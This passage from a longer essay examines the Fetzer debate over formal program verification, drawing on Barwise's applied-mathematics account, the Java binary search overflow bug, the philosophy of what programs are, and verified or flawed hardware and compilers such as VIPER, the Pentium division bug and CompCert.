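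Paulson concludes that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He asked Gerwin Klein how engineers test seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions have all been verified. Klein replied that they test the code the proof assumes is correct and the kernel versions it does not cover. They also test verified code to measure its speed and confirm that it does what they intended.

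## The reply that program proofs are applied mathematics

Several of Fetzer's critics agreed that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do, but denied that this was a special weakness of program proofs. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will stand either. They calculate how it should behave using equations that describe steel only approximately, and the calculation is still useful. On this view, a program proof is applied mathematics, and people should judge it as they judge other applied mathematics. The critics disagreed about what such a proof establishes.

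### From gates to programs

In a letter of March 1989, William Bevier, Michael Smith (not Brian Cantwell Smith) and William Young treated verification as a physical science. Its goal, in words Barwise quotes, was to make "highly accurate predictions about the behavior of programs running on computers".

One of their examples was the AND gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output. The corresponding Boolean function gives an output of 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bevier and his co-authors granted that physical gates, which can break, do not always follow this abstract rule, but they thought the gap between gate and function too small for Fetzer's objections to matter. They wrote that anyone who denied all connection between the two would have to deny that mathematics can usefully describe reality, and that physical science would then be impossible. Fetzer denied only that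 deduction could establish the connection, so the claim about the size of the gap is the stronger part of their reply.

The example is well chosen, because proofs can connect a program almost all the way down to the circuits that run it. A researcher can prove that a program does its job if each machine instruction works as described, and that each instruction works as described if the gates do. Only the gates then have to be tested, and an engineer can test a gate in all four cases. J Strother Moore, a leading researcher in the field, wrote in 1989 that "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer quoted the sentence in his message to Charlie Martin from the Philosophy Dept account, and remarked drily that it should be welcome news to commanders of cruise missiles. Martin thought Moore's statement was close to a tautology, like saying that an engine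 will behave as predicted if its components behave as modelled.

Martin understated the value of such a proof. A processor with perfect gates can still add incorrectly if somebody connected them wrongly, and a program can be wrong even on a perfect processor. A proof of Moore's conditional for a particular system rules out both kinds of mistake.

### A proof as evidence

The editor of *Communications* invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute into perspective, and they blamed both sides in their April 1989 article. According to Barwise, they faulted the advocates of verification for overselling it. Ladkin, writing to Randell thirty years later, recalled their anecdote about a teacher who suggested that programs need no testing if developed by the right method.

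Dobson and Randell accused Fetzer of confusing the reasons something is so with people's reasons for believing it, which are usually weaker. An infection gives a patient a fever, while a thermometer reading gives the doctor a reason to believe the patient has one. In their view, a proof is like the thermometer reading. The circuits produce the division program's correct answer, and the proof is only evidence that they will. Dobson and Randell wrote that nobody can prove the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly, although a single failure can falsify it. A proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

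This separates evidence from explanation a little too sharply. The invariant x = r + y·q explains why the division program gets the right answer on a machine that subtracts properly, but not why the machine subtracts properly. Fetzer's point was about the machine, and there the distinction holds.

### Two ways of applying mathematics

Barwise thought these defenders had too quickly given up an important claim, that verification was mathematics. They were willing to call it science instead so that they could still say their results were about physical computers. He started from the old philosophical puzzle of how reasoning about abstract objects can tell anyone about the physical world. Applied mathematics plainly does so, and whatever makes the rest of applied mathematics possible should make program verification possible too.

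Barwise described two methods. In the axiomatic method, people state assumptions about real things and deduce the consequences, as Euclid did for lines and triangles. In the modelling method, which is more common, they represent the real things with abstract objects they already understand, such as numbers or sets, so the theorems are about the abstract objects. The Lebesgue integral, for example, models the physical process of finding areas, and most of computer science uses sets to model computers. Barwise regarded the methods as the ends of a continuum.

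With either method, what the theorem tells people about the world comes with a condition:

- In the axiomatic method, the theorem is true of the world if the axioms are.
- In the modelling method, the theorem corresponds to a fact if the model fits closely enough.

Mathematics can prove a theorem about a model but usually can't show that the model fits. Barwise identified this limitation with what Fetzer called relativity. He thought it ruled out absolute certainty but left room for "deep and justified conviction", because people can have good grounds for believing that a model fits.

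A model fits only if its crucial features correspond to features of the real thing, at least in normal circumstances. In the division program, some electrical state of the memory must correspond to each value of r, and the circuits must turn the state for 6 into the state for 2 when they subtract 4. Evidence that a model fits usually comes from successful predictions. But when people have built the thing themselves, as with a computer, they may also understand why the model fits.

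Barwise used the term "fallacy of identification" for treating a mathematical model as if it were the thing modelled. Mathematicians naturally do this while looking for a proof, because their intuitions about the real thing guide them, but it is a mistake to continue once the proof is finished. He found Fetzer clear about the difference between a computer and a model of one, and Fetzer's opponents much less so. Their papers often left it unclear whether a theorem was about the computer or the model.

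The only reason Barwise found in Fetzer's article for treating computers as a special case was that a program causes things to happen in a machine. He replied that physicists deal with causes all the time, and that people understand how a program drives a computer better than they understand most causes. He judged the mathematical models of programs and computers to be "in above average shape".

### Formal proofs as models of proofs

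Barwise cleared Fetzer of the fallacy about computers but accused him of committing it about proofs. Fetzer had counted only formal proofs, with every step written out, as genuine. Barwise answered that formal proofs are mathematical objects that logicians devised quite recently to model something people had been doing since the ancient Greeks. There are as many systems of formal rules as there are logic textbooks, so no one system can be the real notion of proof. He cited the logician Georg Kreisel's observation that 99 per cent of mathematicians don't know the rules of any of these systems but still give correct proofs.

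The model can fail to fit in two ways. Some published systems had faulty rules and so accepted invalid reasoning, and every published system left out some good arguments. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that the larger of x and y plus the smaller equals x + y. She may assume that x is the larger and say that the other case follows by symmetry. Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for this step. A formal proof must either prove the second case too or include a separate argument that swapping x and y makes no difference.

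Barwise feared that an automated checker would reject some of the clearest proofs about programs. He also thought that viewing proofs as formal derivations led people to write specifications in logical notation, and that they often made mistakes when translating from English. He preferred the careful English of ordinary mathematics, except where somebody hoped to have a computer produce or check the proof. That exception now covers a large body of work, including the proof of the four-colour theorem checked in Coq in 2005.

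The charge weakens Fetzer's answer to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, which relied on the contrast between proofs and sketches. It does not affect his argument about machines, because an informal proof is no better than a formal one at showing whether a circuit subtracts correctly.

### Satellites and flipped bits

In his letter to Barwise, Dudley compared verification to predicting a satellite's orbit, which people can do very accurately without claiming to prove where the satellite will be. The comparison is fair with regard to certainty, but small errors have very different effects in the two cases.

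Suppose an engineer's figure for the radius of a circular orbit is wrong by one metre. The orbital period is proportional to the radius raised to the power 3/2, so the percentage error in the period is one and a half times the percentage error in the radius. The satellite travels 2π times the radius in each orbit, so the radius cancels out and the predicted position is wrong by 1.5 × 2π × 1 metre, or about 9.4 metres, after each orbit. A satellite in low orbit completes about fifteen orbits a day, so the prediction drifts by roughly 140 metres a day, and halving the error in the radius would halve the drift.

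Suppose the division program is about to divide 14 by 4, and a fault flips one bit of the divisor. In binary, 4 is 100. If the last bit flips, the divisor becomes 101, which is 5, and the program gives a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 4. If the first bit flips, the divisor becomes 000, and the program runs forever. Faults of the same physical size can therefore have different kinds of effects.

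Barwise had written that if axioms are close to the truth, conclusions will be too, provided that the world is "continuous enough". This condition holds for the satellite but not for the program. The program depends instead on his other requirement, that the crucial features of the model match those of the machine, and engineers design digital circuits to meet it. For example, a gate might treat any signal below 1 volt as 0 and any signal above 2 volts as 1, and send out a fresh signal of 0 or 3 volts. If a 3-volt signal sags to 2.6 volts, the next gate still reads it as 1 and sends out a full 3 volts. Each gate therefore removes small errors, whereas the satellite's accumulate. But if the signal falls below 1 volt, the bit is wrong, and the damage can be large however small the fault.

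The applied mathematics reply therefore depends on bits going wrong very rarely. A processor that carries out a billion operations a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour. To keep the chance of a fault in that hour below 1 per cent, the chance of a fault in each operation must be below about three in a million billion. Only measurement can show whether a particular processor is that reliable, as Fetzer would have insisted. Getting the same result on many computers, as happened when they compiled Alpöge's Lean proof, is good evidence against stray faults but poor evidence against a design mistake that every copy of a chip shares. This is a good reason to extend proofs down to the logic gates.

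The lack of continuity also strengthens the case for proof. If a bridge holds under 10 tonnes and under 20, an engineer can trust it with 15. A programmer can't assume that a program that works on two inputs will also work on those between them, which was the point of Paulson's exploding car. Tests therefore establish less about programs than about bridges, which makes a proof that covers every input more valuable.

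Programmers often know which of their assumptions are false, which gives them an advantage over physicists. Paulson quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that nobody knows the limitations of an empirical law. Newton's laws, for example, were accurate enough to land people on the moon, but they fail for electrons. A programmer who assumes that the compiler has no bugs and the chip will never overheat can deal with each assumption separately, for instance by testing the compiler or fitting a fan.

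### The right program for the wrong job

The argument so far concerns what Barwise called program correctness, which means that a program running on a machine carries out a given algorithm. He distinguished it from computer system correctness, which means that the machine does the job people want done in the world. A proof of program correctness takes the algorithm as given, and he thought this assumed at least half of what needed to be shown.

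A mistaken report of a real accident shows the difference. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), an online discussion that Fetzer started from his department's account, Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois brought up the radiation machine that had killed several patients. Johnson had heard that an operator typed too large a number and the machine emitted too much power. He said he would have written a single subroutine to turn on the power and made it reject any amount above a fixed limit. After testing the low-level commands, he would "KNOW" that the program could never command a fatal amount.

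Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who had signed the letter against Fetzer, was an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents. She replied that the machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. Johnson's limit would presumably have let the beam through, since the power was correct. His subroutine would have met its specification, and the patient would still have received the overdose.

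Leveson blamed poor programming and knew of two faults in the code, so incorrect programs can kill people too. But attempting a proof would have been sure to expose those faults only if the specification had required the filter to be in place.

Barwise was optimistic about program correctness. New languages divided programs into parts that people could verify separately, and programmers could write with a later proof in mind. In his limited experience such proofs seldom needed much ingenuity, and he thought a program whose proof did need it was suspect. (Maurer's eleven-line sorting program would have failed that test.)

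He was much less hopeful about computer system correctness, which requires a model of the environment, including users. He wrote that many so-called bugs are situations or uses that the designers failed to anticipate. He called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user, since a good model might have to include what she believes about the program, what she wants from it and how well she can handle a mouse.

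The comparison with physics is weakest here. A satellite's orbit does not depend on what anyone believes about it, but the behaviour of a computer system often does. Barwise cited Brian Cantwell Smith on this point and acknowledged many conversations with him. Leveson later took a similar view. In a *Communications* column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The first statement is very close to Smith's idea of relative consistency.

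### What Fetzer accepted

Fetzer could agree with most of this. In his answer to *Editorial Process Verification*, which had ten signatories, he had defined applied mathematics as the description of abstract structures that are supposed to have physical counterparts. In the online discussion of February 1990, he set out eight positions and judged each one.

| Position | Fetzer's verdict |
|---|---|
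| Formal proofs can conclusively guarantee a program's performance | False |
| They can provide only relative, inconclusive evidence of it | True |
| They should be the only method of assessing reliability | False |
| They should be the principal method | False |
| They should be one method among several | True |
| Verification always requires a formal proof | False |
| It always requires a proof sketch | Open to debate |
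| It always requires deductive reasoning | True |

Martin, who had spent weeks attacking Fetzer, replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". Johnson, however, argued that a proof lets a programmer conclude that the code contains no "dumb coding errors", so he thought "inconclusive" wrongly suggested that a proof settles nothing. He also objected to calling proof a way of assessing reliability, arguing that a proof makes software more reliable but does not measure how reliable it is.

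They still disagreed about how much people should rely on a proof alone. Fetzer wrote in the Philosophy Dept message that relying on one was acceptable for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy, where the need for testing was far greater. Martin doubted it was acceptable even for the game, since no proof shows that people will enjoy playing it. The comparison with applied mathematics can't settle how much confidence a proof deserves, because that depends on the evidence for each model. A proof based on a well-tested model of a processor deserves far more confidence than one based on an untested guess about how nurses will use a machine.

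The other disagreement was about how verifiers describe their results. Fetzer complained to Martin that the more modest views had "not been much in evidence until this debate arose". More recently, the blogger egdaylight made a similar complaint about Andrew Appel and other computer scientists working on "deep specification", who wrote that whatever they prove about a program "will actually hold when the program runs". Egdaylight called this a category mistake, because the proof is about a mathematical model, not the program in the machine, but agreed that verification has a lot to offer in practice. On Barwise's account, the sentence only lacks the condition that the machine must fit the model, though anyone who depends on the program still needs to know who has checked that it does.

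## Whether a program is a text, an abstract object or a physical process

The charge of a category mistake depends on what "program" refers to, and people in the dispute used the word for different things. McCarthy called a program a mathematical object, while Fetzer usually meant something that makes a machine act. Other key words also changed meaning. According to egdaylight, Hoare consistently used "computer" for a physical device in 1969, but in a 1972 paper the word sometimes refers to a mathematical abstraction that can compute forever.

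### Three meanings of "program"

Hoare's division program is a text, a string of symbols that begins "r := x; q := 0". A compiler can check that its brackets match, but whether the program divides correctly depends on the language's semantics, the rules that give every expression a meaning. If a language used the minus sign for addition, the same string would describe a loop that made r larger on every pass and never ended.

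Given a semantics, the text denotes an abstract object, which has no physical properties such as location or temperature. Hähnle's *Program and Code* uses the simplest kind of semantics, in which this object is a set that pairs each input with its output. For the division program, the set pairs 14 and 4 with a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. It contains no pair for 14 and 0, because the program never finishes on that input. A more detailed semantics gives a state machine, which also records the steps, such as r taking the values 14, 10, 6 and 2. Long division computes the same function as repeated subtraction but is a different state machine.

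"Program" can also refer to an electrical process in a particular computer. This process takes time, uses power and stops if the computer is unplugged. It gives the right answer if the computer ends in a state that people read as 3 and 2.

| What "program" refers to | A claim that makes sense about it | How people can establish the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A text | It follows the grammar of the language | By inspecting the text |
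| The function or state machine that the text denotes | It meets its specification | By proof |
| A process in a particular computer | It will give the right answer | By proof together with evidence about the machine |

Philosophers relate such things by distinguishing types from tokens. The word "banana" contains six letters if we count every occurrence, or token, but only three if we count the types b, a and n. Hoare's text is a type, and every printed or stored copy is a token of it. The sequence 14, 10, 6, 2 is also a type, and every run that goes through it is a token. Hoare's theorem is about types, so it applies to a run only if the run is a token of the sequence that his rules determine. It therefore doesn't apply to a run on the defective machine, whose circuit calculates 6 − 4 as 3.

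The word "abstract" is also ambiguous. Wiggershaus points out that computer scientists call a programming language abstract if it omits details of the hardware, so Java is more abstract than a chip's own instructions. But those instructions, considered as strings of symbols, are also abstract in the philosopher's sense that they are not physical and cause nothing. A compiler therefore translates one abstract object into another. Only the last step leads from symbols to circuits, and a program can go wrong before that step.

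### The binary search bug

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the item. It repeats this on the remaining half, so it can search a billion entries in about thirty steps. The program stores the first and last positions of the remaining part as low and high, and calculates the middle as (low + high)/2, rounded down.

Programmers often get the details of binary search wrong. Jon Bentley set it as a problem in courses at IBM and Bell Labs, and Dasdan (2026) reports in *Binary Search Variants* that about 90 per cent of the professionals still had bugs in their code after thirty minutes of testing and fixing it. In his 1986 book, *Programming Pearls*, Bentley used a loop invariant to prove a version correct.

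Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that this version contained a bug, although Bentley had both proved it correct and tested it. Bloch had attended Bentley's first algorithms lecture at Carnegie Mellon and later wrote the binary search in Java's standard library. His code had the same bug, which went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

The bug is in the calculation of the middle. Java's ordinary integers have 32 binary digits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a sum is larger than that, it wraps round to a negative number, as if the computer had subtracted 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Suppose a program has to search a huge list between positions 1,500,000,000 and 1,600,000,000:

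    1,500,000,000 + 1,600,000,000 = 3,100,000,000
    3,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,194,967,296
    −1,194,967,296 ÷ 2            = −597,483,648

No list has an item at a negative position, so Java stops the program with an error. In C the results are unpredictable. Bloch's fix calculates low + (high − low)/2 instead, which gives 1,500,000,000 + 50,000,000, or 1,550,000,000. No number in this calculation is larger than high.

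Bloch wrote that the bug can appear in lists of 2³⁰ items or more, roughly a billion. The exact threshold is one item higher, because the last position in a list of 2³⁰ items is 2³⁰ − 1, and twice that still fits. Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. This is good advice, but Bentley's tests could not have exposed this bug, because lists that long were inconceivable in the 1980s.

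### Unlimited integers and 32-bit integers

Bentley's proof assumes that (low + high)/2 is the average of low and high, rounded down. This is true of mathematical integers, which have no largest member, but not of 32-bit integers. The same text therefore denotes one function under the semantics Bentley's proof assumed and another under Java's rules.

Bentley knew that the proof left this open. In an exercise reprinted in *Programming Pearls*, he called the proof "unfinished by some standards" and asked how the reader would show that the program is free of errors such as word overflow. A reader who answered for 32-bit integers would have found that the proof needs a limit on the length of the list.

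A verification tool can find the error in the same way. In *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, Marché and Filliâtre gave the faulty version and its specification to a tool for verifying C programs. The tool had to prove that low + high would not overflow, and could not. Dasdan used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny's integers are unlimited, so it would not have rejected the faulty version unless Dasdan had added a line asserting that the sum never exceeds 2,147,483,647. With that line added, Dafny rejected the faulty program there and verified the repaired one.

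The mismatch was between two abstract objects, and neither tool examined a chip. A proof that used the right semantics would have exposed the mismatch. Unlike the defective subtraction circuit, this bug is poor evidence for Fetzer's argument, because the chips added exactly as their designers intended.

The case also shows why it makes little sense to call a text correct. Dasdan notes that Python's standard library still uses the expression that failed in Java, and that it gives the right answer because Python's integers have no fixed limit. So none of Dasdan's more than 9,500 Python tests could have detected an overflow. The C standard leaves the result of an overflow undefined. Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that this made Bloch's original repair for C unreliable too, and Bloch corrected it in February 2008, about twenty months after publishing it.

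Bentley's result holds in Java in a weaker form. Whenever low + high overflows, the sum wraps to a negative number, so the program stops with an error and never returns a wrong position. The Java program is therefore correct by Hoare's standard of partial correctness, even though a search can crash.

Hähnle writes that most verification tools let their users assume unlimited integers, even though this is generally incorrect. Multiplication that wraps round is hard to specify and harder to reason about, and few people want a program whose correctness depends on 2 × 2³⁰ being −2³¹. He argues that the right choice of semantics depends on the "application context", meaning what the program is for and which aspects of its behaviour matter. Assuming unlimited integers is harmless when a program searches a list of a few thousand names, but not when it searches lists as large as those Bloch said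 were common at Google.

egdaylight recommends using several complementary models of the same C program. Binary search needs at least two of them. A proof with unlimited integers shows that halving the list finds the item, and a proof with 32-bit integers shows that the machine's arithmetic is up to the job.

### Philosophers on what programs are

In 1972 the US Supreme Court had to decide what kind of thing a program is. *Mind the Gap* (Wiggershaus 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Lille, opens with the case. Gary Benson and Arthur Tabbot of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to patent a method for converting numbers from one binary code to another. It would turn 14, for example, from 0001 0100, which encodes the digits 1 and 4 separately, into the ordinary binary number 1110. The Court refused the patent. Patents protect inventions such as machines and processes, and copyright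 protects creative works such as texts. A mathematical method is neither a machine nor a text, so it fits awkwardly into both categories.

James Moor, an American philosopher, argued in 1978 that the distinction between software and hardware is practical and does not separate two kinds of thing. People can describe a program symbolically, as instructions, or physically, as a pattern in some medium. Moor stressed that every program has a physical form, even if it is only ink on paper. On this view, Fetzer and the verifiers were describing the same thing at different levels. Even if so, a proof covers only what its description of the program includes, and a symbolic description leaves out physical faults such as cracks in a chip.

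Timothy Colburn, one of Fetzer's co-editors, called software a "concrete abstraction". He distinguished a program's medium of description, a text in a formal language, from its medium of execution, the circuits. The phrase fits the way programmers talk about writing a program and then watching it run, but it doesn't explain how one thing could be both abstract and concrete.

Nurbay Irmak avoided this problem by arguing in 2012 that software is a wholly abstract artifact. In his view, it has no location but is created at a particular time, like a piece of music. This fits the fact that people create programs, whereas nobody creates a mathematical function, at least if functions exist timelessly. It also allows a program to remain the same program through many versions. A proof, however, has to be about a particular version, because it may not hold for the next.

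Wiggershaus finds it "utterly puzzling" that a program could be both abstract and concrete, and rejects the view that programs have a dual nature. In the thesis, "program" is an umbrella term for several things, some abstract and some physical, which people connect when they use a machine to compute. Similarly, "newspaper" can refer to a company that employs two hundred people or to a printed copy that gets wet in the rain, but no single object is both.

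Wiggershaus's view is the most useful for the verification dispute because it requires people to specify which thing a claim is about. It also matches the approach of egdaylight's blog, where the post *Analysis Tools and Michael Hicks* separates "mathematical programs", which are abstract objects, from "computer programs", which it classes as technical artefacts.

### How a physical process can be a run of a program

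If a program's text, its function and its runs are different things, something has to connect them. Philosophers call this connection implementation. William Rapaport describes it as interpretation, in which each level of a computer system gives meaning to the level above, down to the hardware. According to Wiggershaus, critics object that this doesn't explain how the hardware gets its meaning.

A machine needs more than physical states that correspond to the division program's states to count as implementing the program, because such a correspondence is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that if a collection has enough members, one can always define relations between them that match any chosen structure of that size. A person with enough ingenuity could match the molecules in a brick wall to the sequence 14, 10, 6, 2, but could not use the wall to divide.

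Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require the causes to match as well as the states. If L is the physical system and H is the computation, their condition is

    τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an interference with the physical system, ω translates it into a change in the computation, and τ translates the physical result into a computational one. The condition is that interfering with the machine and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the computation and running it.

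For example, suppose an engineer pauses the division of 14 by 4 after one pass, when r is 10 and q is 1, and forces the memory that holds r into the state that represents 3. Under Hoare's rules the loop must stop, because 4 ≤ 3 is false, leaving r at 3 and q at 1. A machine that implements the program will do the same. Moving a few molecules in the wall would have no such effect. Geiger and colleagues apply their account to a neural network with thirteen variables, which implements a small logic circuit even though four of the variables correspond to nothing in the circuit.

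Wiggershaus treats implementation as a relation with three parts instead of two. The third part is the user, because a physical system computes something only when somebody uses it that way. This need not conflict with the causal account, since the causes determine which computations a machine could carry out for its users, who decide what its states stand for.

### Miscomputation

A machine that calculates 6 − 4 as 3 is making a mistake, but its electrons obey the same physical laws as those in a working machine. It also carries out some computation perfectly, though not the one its owner wanted. Philosophers call a computer's failure to compute what it should "miscomputation". Physics alone can't define what a computer should compute, so it can't explain why the machine's answer is a mistake.

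Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science at the University of Essex, argued that the specification provides the missing standard. He drew on work about everyday artefacts such as coffee makers. A coffee maker's function is to brew coffee, and it is broken if its physical structure fails to do that. The function comes from the intentions of the people who design and use it. On Turner's account, as Wiggershaus explains it, a specification gives a program its function in the same way. Without a specification, a program could do something unexpected but not something wrong.

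Testing a program, like proving it correct, therefore requires knowing what people meant the machine to do. An observer who recorded every voltage in a computer for a year could not tell from the recording alone whether it had made an error.

Computers have many levels, each with its own specification, so one event can be right at one level and wrong at another. When low + high wraps round to −1,194,967,296, the addition is correct by Java's rules, but the line of code containing it is wrong because it is meant to find the middle of a list. If a chip miscalculates 6 − 4, the fault starts in the hardware and may cause errors at every level above it. Giuseppe Primiero objected that Turner's account links only neighbouring levels and is therefore too limited an account of miscomputation. Primiero's own account covers the whole series of levels, so it can distinguish errors by where they arise.

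On Turner's account, a program is wrong only by comparison with a specification, which supports Smith's point about relative consistency. But once somebody has specified that the program must find the middle of the list, the answer −597,483,648 is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion.

### How much of the dispute was about words

Hähnle uses "program" only for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. In these terms, he agrees with Fetzer that nobody can formally verify code, because its behaviour depends on endless physical conditions. But he accuses Fetzer of inferring that nobody can verify programs either, and calls this "Fetzer's fallacy". Javier Blanco and Pío García have also argued that a category mistake is present throughout the dispute.

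Hähnle's accusation is unfair to Fetzer, who drew the same distinction and complained that verifiers ignored it. The two accuse opposite sides of the same confusion, but they agree about what a proof can and can't establish. To this extent the dispute is verbal, since Fetzer was denying that proofs could guarantee the performance of a physical process, while most of his critics meant an abstract object when they insisted that programs are provable.

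Not every disagreement disappears in this way. Ladkin said explicitly that by a program he meant "something that executes on" hardware, so his refrigerator counterexample addressed Fetzer's actual claim and forced a small correction.

Fetzer's argument survives only where it concerns the step from the abstract object to the process. Calling one thing "program" and the other "code" does not show that a particular computer implements the program. Engineers can test the causal correspondence that Geiger and colleagues describe, but they can't try every interference with every chip.

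Hähnle thinks this gap is small in practice. Compilers and related tools introduce very few errors, memory and communication links correct many of their own errors, and he finds surprisingly few reports of fatal accidents directly traceable to software failures. He adds that an engineer who has designed a bridge must still have it built, whereas a programmer can produce a running program with a mouse click. These are good reasons for confidence, but they are observations about real machines, the kind of evidence that Fetzer said a proof could not replace.

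However, Fetzer's argument applies to fewer failures than it might seem to. Nothing physical had gone wrong in the binary search bug, although it looked like a case of theory failing on real computers. Deduction could find the error once somebody had written down the right rules for integers. The reach of Fetzer's argument depends on how often systems fail because a machine malfunctions, and how often they fail because people have proved theorems about the wrong rules.

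## What verified chips, compilers and operating systems have shown

Since the 1980s, researchers have proved theorems about working chips, compilers and operating systems, and people have later found faults in some of these systems. The faults help show how often broken machines are the cause.

### VIPER, a chip sold as proved

In the mid-1980s John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed a microprocessor called VIPER at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory. They intended it for aircraft, nuclear power stations and other places where a fault could kill people. They kept the design simple so that people could verify it, and described it at four levels:

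- The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers, the processor's own small stores.
- The major-state model divides each instruction into steps.
- The block model is a diagram of the main components, with a description of what each one calculates.
- The gate-level design is detailed enough for a factory to make the chip.

A complete proof would have shown that each level does what the level above requires. The laboratory hired Cambridge University to work on the upper levels, and Avra Cohn used a proof assistant called HOL to prove that the major-state model agrees with the top-level specification. The proof took more than a million steps.

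Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) why this ensured little. Both levels used the same expression for the unit that does arithmetic, so she never had to work out what the unit calculated. The proof would have succeeded even if the unit had calculated 6 − 4 as 3. The block model does include the arithmetic. Cohn deduced what the model does for each instruction, but never finished comparing the results with the top-level specification. The designers had checked the gates against the block model mainly by simulation.

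Cohn found minor errors in both of the upper descriptions, but none appeared in the VIPER chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This showed how loosely the descriptions were tied to the chips, which could also contain errors that the descriptions did not. Cohn herself mistakenly swapped the names of two lines when she translated the block diagram into logic. The faulty version gave plausible results, and she noticed the swap only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

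The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof based on it could show that resetting worked properly.

Meanwhile, companies selling VIPER promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification in one advertisement and claimed in another that the gate-level design had been proven to conform. Cohn wrote that the second claim could be called false, since as far as she knew nobody had formally proved anything at or near the level of gates. She warned that people who took such statements as assurances that the design would not fail could cause a catastrophe.

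MacKenzie (1996) reports in *Knowing Machines* that *New Scientist* had called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that the designers had "intensively simulated and informally checked" VIPER but had not formally verified it. Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin of their draft.

The chip's first civil customer, an Australian company developing a control system for railway crossings, threatened to sue. The Ministry answered that the matter was one of "interpretation of the words", according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) passed on in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry for misrepresentation. Sales had also suffered because VIPER was slow and most customers preferred processors they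 already knew. Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard.

The judges would have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof, although nobody had found a bug in the chips themselves. As MacKenzie notes, the Ministry's defenders could have argued that most of mathematics has no fully formal proof either. Fetzer and Barwise had the same disagreement about sketches and formal proofs, but now a company's survival depended on it.

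### The Pentium's missing table entries

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Multiplying the answer by the divisor and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 should leave 0, but with the Pentium's answer it left 256. A program that checked its own results, as Charlie Martin recommended, would have caught the error.

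The Pentium used a faster version of long division. At each step it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table, using the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. Five entries in the table were 0 when they should have been 2. Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would give a wrong answer, and that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. This did not reassure customers, and Intel eventually offered to replace every affected chip and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

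Every chip matched its design, but the design contained an error that engineers could have found by deduction before the factory made any chips. Random testing was unlikely to find an error that rare.

Chip companies have used proofs to check parts of their own processors. AMD, Intel's main competitor, brought in J Strother Moore and Matt Kaufmann, who worked with AMD's Tom Lynch to prove the division method of its next processor correct. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that proof had replaced most testing by simulation for the part of the Core i7 processor that does calculations. Centaur Technology, a much smaller maker of compatible processors, found a bug in its addition circuits while verifying them.

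Arithmetic suits proof unusually well because everyone agrees on the right answer. Other parts of a chip are harder to verify. In *Microcode Verification*, Davis, Slobodova and Swords of Centaur wrote that researchers had published little on verifying microcode, the internal instructions that control much of a processor. Microcode has little documentation, and the meaning of its commands keeps changing.

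### Random programs against C compilers

Proofs about program texts also rely on compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how often compilers fail. They wrote a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs, had several compilers translate each program, and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

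The method works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with undefined effects, such as the integer overflow in the binary search bug, so Csmith had to avoid them all.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Developers routinely used some of these compilers for safety-critical software.

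One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had proved correct with a proof assistant. The team found six bugs in its unproved front end, the part that reads and interprets the C text. In one, the compiler treated both numbers in the comparison −1 ≤ 1 as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the comparison false.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert put −44,432 in an instruction field that holds a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler, which runs next, rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. The binary search proof had also left out a limit on the size of numbers.

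CompCert also crashed a few times during translation, but the team found no wrong translations in its middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster. They had designed Csmith to look for middle-end bugs in particular, and had found them in all the other compilers. At least 49 of the 79 bugs in GCC were in the middle end. After the first bug reports, Leroy extended CompCert's proof to cover more of the front end. The team then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

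This is some of the best evidence that proofs about a model can make a difference to real machines. Of the compilers Yang and colleagues tested, only the one with a proof passed. Fetzer could still say that they learned this by experiment, but they were testing a prediction that came from the proof.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system consists of computers that work together over a network, for instance to keep several copies of the same data. Their programs follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, which has to work even if messages go missing or a computer crashes. Programmers often get protocols wrong because they can't think of every order in which events might happen.

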